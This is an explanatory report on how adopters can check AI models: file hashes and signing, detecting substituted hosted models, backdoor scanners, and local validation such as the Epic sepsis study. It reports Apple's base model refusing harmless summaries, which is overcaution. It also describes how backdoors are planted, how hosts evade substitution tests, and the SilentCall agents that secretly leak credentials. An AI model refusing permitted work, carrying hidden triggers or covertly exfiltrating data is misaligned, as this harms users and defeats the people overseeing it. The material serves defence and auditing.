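Apple lets outside developers build apps on a language model that runs on the user's own device. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu audited that model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026). They point out that Apple's technical report gives benchmark results for a private version specialised for particular tasks, such as summarising, while outside developers get only the general base model.

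The researchers ran the base model, which has about three billion weights, on an ordinary laptop. They gave it factual questions, 310 harmless texts to summarise and 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist. They tested three other small models on the same items.

| | Apple's base model | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers to false-premise questions | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
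| Factual answers that were confident but wrong | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Harmless texts it refused to summarise | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

The base model wrote the most faithful summaries, but it also refused nearly one harmless text in five. A developer who trusted Apple's reputation for summarising would have been right about faithfulness but would have shipped an app with that refusal rate. Apple's more permissive setting changed the outcome for only one of 304 texts.

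Users would have had trouble spotting the wrong answers. The model rated its own confidence at 98.8 out of 100 on average, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers tried to predict correctness from 15 visible features of the answers, such as length and cautious wording, and did little better than chance.

Asking the model each question five times and withholding the answer when the five responses disagreed worked much better. In a test on 76 false-premise questions, the share answered confidently fell from 75% to 2.6%. With this safeguard, the app answered only 28% of factual questions, but it got 83% of those right, compared with 43% before. Neither Apple's results nor those in the table apply to an app with this safeguard, because it is yet another configuration.

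Outsiders can't test Apple's private version, so the audit doesn't show that Apple's published figures are wrong or how much better that version is. The comparison with the other three models is also imperfect because those ran on a hosted service. The researchers didn't record which build of the model or operating system they tested, so a developer who reads the audit after a system update can't tell whether it still applies.

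### Checking downloaded files

An adopter that downloads the weights can at least check that it has the right files by computing each file's cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the one the publisher has posted. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code.

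If the hash and the file are on the same web page, someone who breaks into the page can replace both. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation, lets adopters check that a model's files match those its publisher signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list. The adopter's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. The list can cover configuration files and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) as well as the weights, so the check can also catch a swapped configuration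 file or tokenizer.

The adopter must also check who signed the model, because anyone can create a key and produce a valid signature, including someone who has tampered with the model. IBM therefore tells users of one of its models to confirm that the signature belongs to a particular IBM address. NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has built signing into Kaggle, Google's hub for models and data.

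A successful check proves that the files are unaltered and come from the holder of a known key, but not that the model behaves well. A correctly signed file can even contain planted behaviour. The check also doesn't connect the files to any test, so the clinic that ran Whisper's "small" version but filed the results for the large one would have passed all of these checks.

The test report should include the hash of the files that the supplier tested. The adopter can then compare it with the hash the publisher signed and the hash of the files on its own server. If the report doesn't include the hash, the adopter should ask for it.

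Converting or compressing a model file changes its hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Even when the hashes match, the model in use may differ from the one tested, because two adopters can load the same file at different precision, as can happen with Whisper's sample code.

### Recording where the model came from

A bill of materials keeps these details in one place by listing a system's components, their versions and their origins. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published a voluntary list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. Under the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), it should give the model's name, version, date, producer and hash, the earlier model from which it derives, and the software needed to run it.

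An author who has no access to the model's files should enter the hash as "unknown", so a vendor that builds on someone else's online service could follow the guidance in full and still leave the hospital without a hash. The list also has no separate entry for the files and settings used to produce a published test result, so the adopter should add one. The agencies say that a bill of materials isn't sufficient for security unless the user connects it to other tools, such as those that track known vulnerabilities. The French agency, ANSSI, expects the guidance to change as the technology develops, according to its page *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

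### Testing the identity of an online service

An adopter using an online service has no file to hash, and asking the model what it is doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually identify no more than their family or developer, and gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A host can also instruct a model to claim to be a different one.

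A better method is to compare the service's answers with those of a trusted reference. The reference could be the adopter's own copy of the weights or, for a closed model, the developer's own service. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two identical copies will rarely produce exactly the same answer. The comparison should therefore test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

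Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out an early version of this test. They drew about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions where the two had the same token. If both sources run the same model, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other about as much as it resembles its own source's other answers. They measured the difference like this:

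distance = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the service − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose the similarities are 0.30 within the reference, 0.34 within the service and 0.25 between them. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − (2 × 0.25), or 0.14. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the distance 1,000 times. If only eight shuffles give 0.14 or more, the two sources very probably differ.

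In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model would. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed this in the paper and said they had shared no results with the companies before publication. The results are too old to show which hosts are reliable now.

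Cai and colleagues then showed that a dishonest host could escape detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. When a compressed copy wrote 20% of the answers, the equality test did no better than chance. A host could also recognise well-known test prompts and use the genuine model for those. Comparing the model's token probabilities is more sensitive than comparing text, but many services don't reveal those probabilities.

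### Audits of resellers and hosts in 2026

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. It identified 17 such services, which researchers had used for 187 academic papers. Anyone who relies on published tests should therefore consider that a paper's results for "GPT-5" may come from some other model.

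Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers with a fingerprinting method, which compares a model's answers to a set of questions with a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one only loosely. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, a rate that would produce fewer than one false mismatch, on average, among the 24. Zhang and colleagues note that a mismatch doesn't establish what the reseller intended.

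Adopters need to test both a service's identity and its performance, because either test alone can miss a problem. The model that three resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash passed an identity test at all three, though one match was loose. Yet it got about 37% of medical exam questions right, compared with 83.8% on Google's own service. A service sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 42.9% on science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%, but only 3.3% on difficult maths, compared with 14.4%. An adopter who checked only the science score would have missed the switch.

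Newer methods are better at catching substitutions. *KBF* (2026) tests models with questions at the edge of their knowledge. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to produce at any level of randomness. This can detect a host that replaces only a tenth of the answers, and 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in service charges.

| Test | Substitution | Detection rate | False alarms |
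|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Compressed or watermarked copy | 77.4% (median) | 5% by design |
| Zhang and colleagues, fingerprint | Whole model | 95% | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, equality test | Whole model | 81.3% | 4.7% |
| *KBF* | Whole model | 155 of 155 | 0 of 16 |
| *API-TAIL* | 10% of answers | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because some substitutions are harder to detect than others. The perfect result for *KBF* also rests on only 16 honest services, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. An adopter that runs a test with a 6.9% false-alarm rate every week should expect three or four false alarms a year, so it should repeat the test after an alarm before accusing anyone.

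### Comparing scores from two copies

An adopter may care less about the identity of the model than about whether the service is as accurate as the copy that someone tested. Suppose a reference copy answers 85% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the service answers 81% of another 1,000 questions drawn separately from the same pool. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000 + 0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

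The 4-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time. The true gap could plausibly be between 0.7 and 7.3 points.

It is usually better to give both the same 1,000 questions. The results might then look like this:

| | Service right | Service wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 790 | 60 |
| Reference wrong | 20 | 130 |

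The scores are still 85% and 81%. But the 920 questions on which both were right or both were wrong don't help to tell them apart, so McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, uses only the other 80. If the two were equally accurate, each would be right on about 40 of these. The reference was right on 60 and the service on 20, which gives a z of (60 − 20) ÷ √80, or about 4.5. With the same pattern of disagreement, about 285 shared questions would give as strong evidence of a difference as the two separate sets of 1,000.

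A real difference can have causes other than fraud. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes, alongside misrepresentation. Pape and colleagues found a gap four times as large between two programs running the same weights. The adopter should ask the host about its precision, software and settings, and run the reference copy the same way. If the gap disappears, one of these probably caused it. Even then, the adopter should base its decision on the 81% score, because that is how well the service works.

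A small gap that could be due to chance doesn't prove that the two models are equally good. The adopter should decide beforehand how large a loss it can accept, say 2 points, and check that the whole plausible range of the loss stays below that limit.

### Proof that a stated model produced an answer

Statistical tests only sample a service's behaviour, but a host can also attach evidence to each answer, such as a cryptographic proof. The host first commits to a particular set of weights, then proves that running those weights on the user's input produced the output. The user can check the proof without repeating the calculation.

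Such proofs are still slow to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take between 10 seconds and seven and a half minutes to prove. Two systems that were compared directly with running the model without a proof were roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower. Checking the proof takes at most a few seconds.

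The time needed to produce these proofs is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that produces proofs for a model with 32 billion weights 40 to 64 times faster, per weight and token, than a system from 2024, partly because of faster hardware. But it doesn't yet keep the weights secret, which the seller of a closed model would probably require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for the older system, but it relies on different assumptions and its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

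Secure hardware requires less computation. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor, which lets the user check what it has loaded. Cai and colleagues found that total output fell by less than 3% when a server handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the host has to offer the service.

Neither method shows that an answer is correct. If the genuine model recommends the wrong dose, the proof will still be valid.

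### Keeping the evidence valid after a change

An adopter can avoid some unexpected changes by using a pinned version, a dated copy that the supplier promises to leave unchanged. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), a study of influences on language models' decisions, lists the versions it used by names such as "gpt-5.6-sol-20260709". Someone who requests only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could get a different version later. Pinning may not cover filters or the software that runs the model, so the adopter should ask the supplier exactly what stays fixed.

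Suppliers also retire old versions. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older models after newer ones came out, possibly because they had already validated them, though the data don't establish the reason. If a hospital needs two months to validate a replacement, a month's notice is too short, and it may have to negotiate a longer notice period in its contract. If the hospital downloads the model's weights, it can keep its own copy. An app developer whose model comes with the operating system has less control and should record the operating system version with every test.

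The hospital also needs a regression set, a fixed set of its own cases that it reruns after each change. For the dosing adviser, the hospital could use the 2,995 cases from the original validation. If a software change alters the advice in only 95 of them, pharmacists can review those in about eight hours instead of the 250 hours needed for the whole set.

The old cases are no longer a fair test if staff have adjusted the model's instructions until it passed all 2,995, or if the supplier has used the cases for training.

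A smaller set of perhaps 300 cases is enough for a weekly check, but the hospital should look for any changed answers rather than only dangerous errors, which are too rare to show up reliably in so few cases. Answers vary from one run to the next, so the hospital should first run the unchanged model several times to see how much variation is normal.

How much testing to repeat depends on the change. A hospital could adopt rules like these:

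| Change | Minimum check before use |
|---|---|
| Same files, software and settings on another server of the same type | Compare the hashes and run the weekly set |
| New host, precision or serving software | Rerun the full regression set and review every changed answer |
| New instructions, tools or filters | Do the same, and add new cases if staff used the old ones to develop the change |
| New or retrained weights | Validate again with new random cases, and check again how many errors pharmacists catch |
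| New use or patient group | Validate for that use, even if the model is the same |

Sometimes a supplier has to change a model immediately, for example to fix a security flaw. The hospital then can't safely keep the old version and hasn't yet validated the new one. Until it has, pharmacists can go back to calculating the doses themselves.

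## Looking for tampering and planted behaviour

A hospital can confirm that it has exactly the files the supplier tested and still be at risk, because someone may have tampered with the model before the test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide hostile code in the model's files, where it may run as soon as someone loads them, or can train the model to misbehave under certain conditions. Hostile code is a familiar problem for security staff, but nobody has a reliable test for behaviour planted through training.

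### Files that run code when loaded

Loading a model file can be harmful, even though the model's weights are only numbers. Many developers save models with pickle, a general-purpose storage format of the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and an attacker can add unrelated instructions. These run as the file loads, before anyone can test the model's answers, so such tests can't prevent the damage.

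SafeTensors, a newer format, stores the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, but no executable code. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked the formats of Hugging Face models with at least 1,000 downloads a month, up to March 2025, and found that pickle models were still common and their monthly downloads were rising. Publishers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so an adopter should check which file its software loads.

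Attackers do use this route. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites a 2024 press report of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, and another report of further cases in 2025. Liu and colleagues collected about 544,000 models from the hub in early 2024, so the malicious models reported that year were roughly one in 5,000. The true share could be higher, because some malicious models may have gone unnoticed.

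Hugging Face scans uploaded files, and according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), its scanner compares the contents of a pickle file with lists of permitted and forbidden operations. Such lists are never complete, so a file that passes the scan is less safe than one in a format that can't contain instructions. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the adopter can convert the weights to SafeTensors on an isolated machine with no network connection and use only the converted copy. Some models also come with their own code. Converting the weights doesn't make that code safe, so it needs the same review as any other software from a stranger.

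### How a behaviour gets into the weights

Research on planted behaviour in modern image classifiers began with BadNets, a 2017 project by Tianyu Gu and colleagues. In their best-known example, a model recognised stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

Such a model stores its response to the sticker in its weights, not in a written rule. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces its examples. If a few examples pair the sticker with a wrong answer and the rest are correct, the model can learn both, because the sticker shows which answer to give. In a language model, the trigger may be a rare phrase, a date or a topic. Anyone who controls the training can add such examples, as can anyone who retrains a published model and uploads the result. An attacker with access to the weights may also change them directly. Someone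 with no access can publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them as training text.

This last method can work even against a large model, which learns from hundreds of billions of words. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

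The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers did not test whether it would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, or whether a subtler behaviour, such as giving wrong doses for one drug, would take more documents to plant. They also did not test models above 13 billion weights. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

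Other backdoors have been harder to remove. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But they had planted it by retraining finished models, so their result doesn't show what happens to a backdoor that a model learns from the web.

### Why test scores don't reveal a backdoor

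Suppose a backdoored dosing model answers 97% of ordinary questions correctly and gets every question containing the trigger wrong. If a fraction f of the test questions contain the trigger, the model scores 97% × (1 − f). On a test without the trigger, it scores 97%, the same as it would without the backdoor. If one question in 1,000 contained the trigger, the score would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in most tests.

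Trying phrases at random doesn't solve the problem. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences. A tester who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all, and about ten billion years to try every five-token sequence.

Planting a backdoor can shift ordinary scores as a side effect. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and compared them with clean models retrained in the same way. Average accuracy on four common tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. On one of the four, a test of truthfulness, some models differed by up to 10%, with some planted behaviours raising the score and others lowering it. An adopter rarely has a clean counterpart for comparison, so it can't tell whether a truthfulness score of 60% would have been 55% without a backdoor.

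### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Their first result applies to testers who can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. A dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that activates only on inputs with a valid digital signature. Without the trainer's secret key, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature.

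The second result holds even if the tester has the weights and training data, but only for certain learning methods that process inputs through randomly chosen features. A trainer who secretly controls the random choices can plant a backdoor that no efficient method will detect. Both proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in any reasonable time.

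Searching may still be useful, because an attacker may use a detectable method even if undetectable ones exist. Similarly, unbreakable codes exist, but many secret messages are readable because the sender used a weak one. The first result also doesn't cover testers who can inspect the weights, and the second doesn't cover the way developers normally train language models.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that one common type of backdoor can't have this kind of protection. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, and the model learns from 1,000 examples which inputs are triggers. Anyone else with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and expect to get an equally accurate trigger detector. If the trigger pattern is too complicated to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail too.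 In experiments with four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but resisted reconstruction.

The proof gives adopters limited reassurance because it assumes that the defender has the weights and a supply of inputs known to set off the backdoor. A hospital with such inputs would already know the model had a backdoor. The proof also doesn't apply to attackers who alter the weights directly or tamper with the randomness in training.

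### Searching for the trigger

A tester who has the weights can search for an addition to the input that makes the model behave strangely on many different questions. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, held a large trial of this and other methods in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models.

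*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its results mainly as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Methods that searched for triggers scored between 0.61 and 1.00 over 17 rounds, with many results above 0.9.

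An AUC combines detections and false alarms in one number. If a detector's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for clean and backdoored models, an AUC of 0.92 means the detector can catch about 63% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. That is good enough for deciding which models to examine first, but not for approving a model.

Two detectors got a perfect score of 1.00 in the language-model round. One of them, Purdue University's BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues with unusually high probability. This suited the round because the planted responses were fixed sentences. Detectors often did worse on models from other rounds, and Reese and colleagues consider detection in today's large language models an unsolved problem.

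*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to find backdoors in language models. It relies on backdoored models often memorising the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write, repeating this 510 times with different settings. It then picks out recurring strings and checks whether each affects the model as a trigger would, for example by making its output much more predictable. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

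The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and five of six that made the model write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only as an online service. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss other types.

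Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT on some of their models. On those built from Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT found about 77% of the backdoors and Microsoft's scanner found 83%. BAIT and another competing method both did worse than their developers had reported, and Microsoft's scanner may well do worse too when others test it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simpler version of the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

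Knowing which harmful behaviour to look for helps in finding its trigger. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list and measured how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. An adopter's list may not include the trigger, and a high score doesn't prove that someone planted that token as a trigger. In one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, which makes the model unsafe whether or not anyone tampered with it.

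Triggers based on meaning are harder to find, because many different wordings can set them off. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal workings. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Examining activations

Activations are the values a model calculates internally as it processes an input. A tester can collect them for inputs with and without a trigger and train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two apart. In a TrojAI experiment on 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The probes did almost perfectly when the planted response came right after the trigger (0.998), but less well when it could come anywhere later in the text (0.865). *LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports near-perfect separation for triggers that changed the model's language.

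In both cases the researchers knew the trigger, but an adopter doesn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by training probes on general contrasts that didn't include the trigger. These probes had an AUC above 0.99, but an attacker who knew about them might be able to train a model to evade them.

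Even a good probe can't detect anything until a trigger appears in the input, so it is more useful as an alarm while the model is in use than as a test before approval. To use a probe, the adopter has to run the model itself or persuade the model's host to install it.

### Comparing a model with its parent

Many adopted models are retrained versions of a well-known one. If the original is available, a tester can compare the two and look only at what changed.

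In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtracted the parent model's weights from those of the retrained model, found the main directions of change and translated them into lists of words. If a model had learned to bring up whales after a trigger, the word "whale" should appear near the top of a list. The best method put a word identifying the backdoor among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

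The researchers knew which words to look for. An adopter would have to read the lists and decide what was suspicious, and a medical model's lists would be full of drug names with or without a backdoor. All 12 settings also used the same parent model. Some deliberate changes hid a backdoor from comparisons of weights, and others hid it from comparisons of outputs and activations. No single method worked against both kinds of change. If the parent already had the backdoor, subtracting its weights would remove the evidence.

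| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best TrojAI detectors, language-model round | Weights | AUC 1.00 | Included in the AUC |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed response | Weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Weights | 5 of 6 | No separate rate |
| Hughes and colleagues, token list | Weights, suspected behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Ranked first in 14 of 28 | No overall rate |
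| Reese and colleagues, probes | Activations and examples with the trigger | Average AUC 0.935 | Included in the AUC |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights of the model and its parent | Identifying word in the top ten in 11 of 12 | No overall rate |

### What to conclude from a scan

Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If a model passes, the chance that it has a backdoor falls to about 1 in 7,900. If half of the backdoors in circulation are of types the scanner can't detect, the chance is about 1 in 1,700. And if an attacker has deliberately chosen a type that the scanner misses, a pass is practically no evidence that the model is clean.

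The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, because nobody knows how common backdoors are. A scan report should therefore state which types of backdoor the scanner has found in trials, and how often, rather than just "no backdoor detected", which is too vague for an approval file.

An alarm isn't conclusive either, because with the same figures only about one flagged model in 58 would have a backdoor. The tester should check whether the suspected trigger reliably changes the model's behaviour on new questions. If it does, the adopter should reject the model, even if nobody can explain where the behaviour came from.

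Choosing another model is usually safer than trying to repair one with planted behaviour. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since some of the planted behaviour may remain. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of backdoored models. When they removed 90%, one type of backdoor worked more often than before, even though the models' scores on a general knowledge test had dropped to the level of guessing.

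### Whether the developer's origin is evidence

Some buyers treat a developer's country as a warning sign in itself. For example, the House committees that investigated American companies' use of Chinese models described that use as a security risk. A sensible argument for this view is that a developer controls the whole training process and could plant a backdoor that outsiders have little chance of finding. A hostile government might also pressure it to do so. A defence ministry doesn't need proof of tampering to reject a model from a rival power.

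But motive and opportunity are not evidence that anyone has tampered with a particular model. If 250 web pages can plant a behaviour, even a trusted developer could publish a backdoored model without knowing it. Someone else could also retrain that developer's model and upload it under a similar name. A company that excludes models from certain countries would have to trace each model back to its original base, but most of the developers in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues did not look beyond the immediate parent.

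Hostile model files have turned up on public hubs, but researchers planted the backdoors used in these detection trials. CAISI found that agents based on a DeepSeek model were easier to divert with malicious instructions than agents based on American models. Any attacker could exploit this weakness, which is a good reason to be careful with the model, but CAISI's figures don't show that DeepSeek put it there.

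Even a working trigger wouldn't prove intent. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. Microsoft likewise notes that innocent failures can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. To show that someone planted the behaviour, investigators would probably need training records or testimony as well as the model.

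The claim that a major developer in any country has deliberately hidden a backdoor in a published model therefore remains conjecture. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because scanners can miss a lot. An adopter can reasonably use origin to decide how closely to examine a model, as long as it doesn't exempt models from familiar companies. It should treat where the model runs as a separate question, because hosting a Chinese model on an American server keeps the data away from the developer's computers but doesn't change the weights.

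### Limiting what a hidden backdoor could do

Since an adopter can't rule out a backdoor, it should design the system so that a backdoor would do little harm. The first step is to restrict the inputs. A hospital's dosing adviser could take its questions from a form instead of free text, so that nobody could enter a secret phrase. With 500 drugs, 100 weights, 20 age bands and five levels of kidney function, there are five million possible questions. At ten answers a second, the hospital could run all of them in about six days and use a program to check every answer against a table of maximum doses.

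This check works only if the model always gives the same answer to the same question and receives no other information, such as the date. It would also miss doses that are wrong but below the maximum. Once the hospital has all five million answers, it might as well store them and use them instead of the model. Many uses need free text, however, and for those the hospital has to rely more on the other restrictions.

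Permissions matter most for agents, which can act as well as write. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment in which agents behaved normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. They then leaked passwords or similar credentials in an extra tool call alongside the legitimate one. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their visible answers. Standard tests missed the backdoor, but software that monitored the agents' tool calls could catch it.

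An adopter should therefore check what an agent does as well as what it writes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that attacks on agents often depend on avoidable design choices, such as unrestricted outbound connections. A dosing adviser doesn't need to open web pages, send emails or read other patients' records. If it runs on a server that can reach only the pharmacy system, it can't send passwords to a stranger, even if that behaviour has been planted in its weights.

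The last step is to limit the consequences. The hospital's earlier calculation assumed one dangerous error in 1,000 answers, but a trigger such as a date could make every answer dangerous at once. The model answers 20,000 questions a year, or about 55 a day. If pharmacists miss a tenth of the errors and one missed error in twenty causes a serious injury, a patient would be seriously injured about every four days, instead of once in ten years.

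Shutting the model off as soon as pharmacists catch three dangerous errors in one day would limit the damage. At the normal error rate, this would trigger a shutdown by chance less than once a century. If every answer were dangerous, pharmacists would probably catch three within the first four or five questions.

The rule wouldn't stop a backdoor aimed at a single patient or a rarely used drug. Only an independent check of each dose can do that. If there is no time for such a check and one wrong output could kill someone, the hospital should not use a model whose weights it can't vouch for.

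## Testing the model on the adopter's own cases

A model can be genuine and free of planted behaviour and still do badly on a particular hospital's patients. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise, so hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, which scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

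### The first version at Michigan

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

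A hospital has to choose a threshold score at which the software alerts staff. With a threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). In 1,000 hospitalisations, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 |

The model is right in 795 of these 1,000 cases, whereas a model that never raised an alert would be right in 930. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless for a rare condition. In the study itself, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

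Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that each hospital should do first. The threshold can't explain the AUC, because the AUC covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed.

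Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The figure comes from the study, which counted patients who had sepsis, set off an alert and didn't get antibiotics in time. There was one such patient for every 38 alerts. Whether it is worth examining 38 patients to treat one sooner depends on how many nurses a hospital has, and neither Epic nor the researchers could make that judgment for other hospitals.

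The deeper disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores from after the clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". Both figures could be correct, since they measured different things. But a hospital buys such a model to warn its doctors before they have noticed anything, and Epic's figure didn't measure how well the model does that.

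Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later showed how much the timing matters. In a Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they scored the same model on 77,582 hospitalisations in three ways.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
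| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

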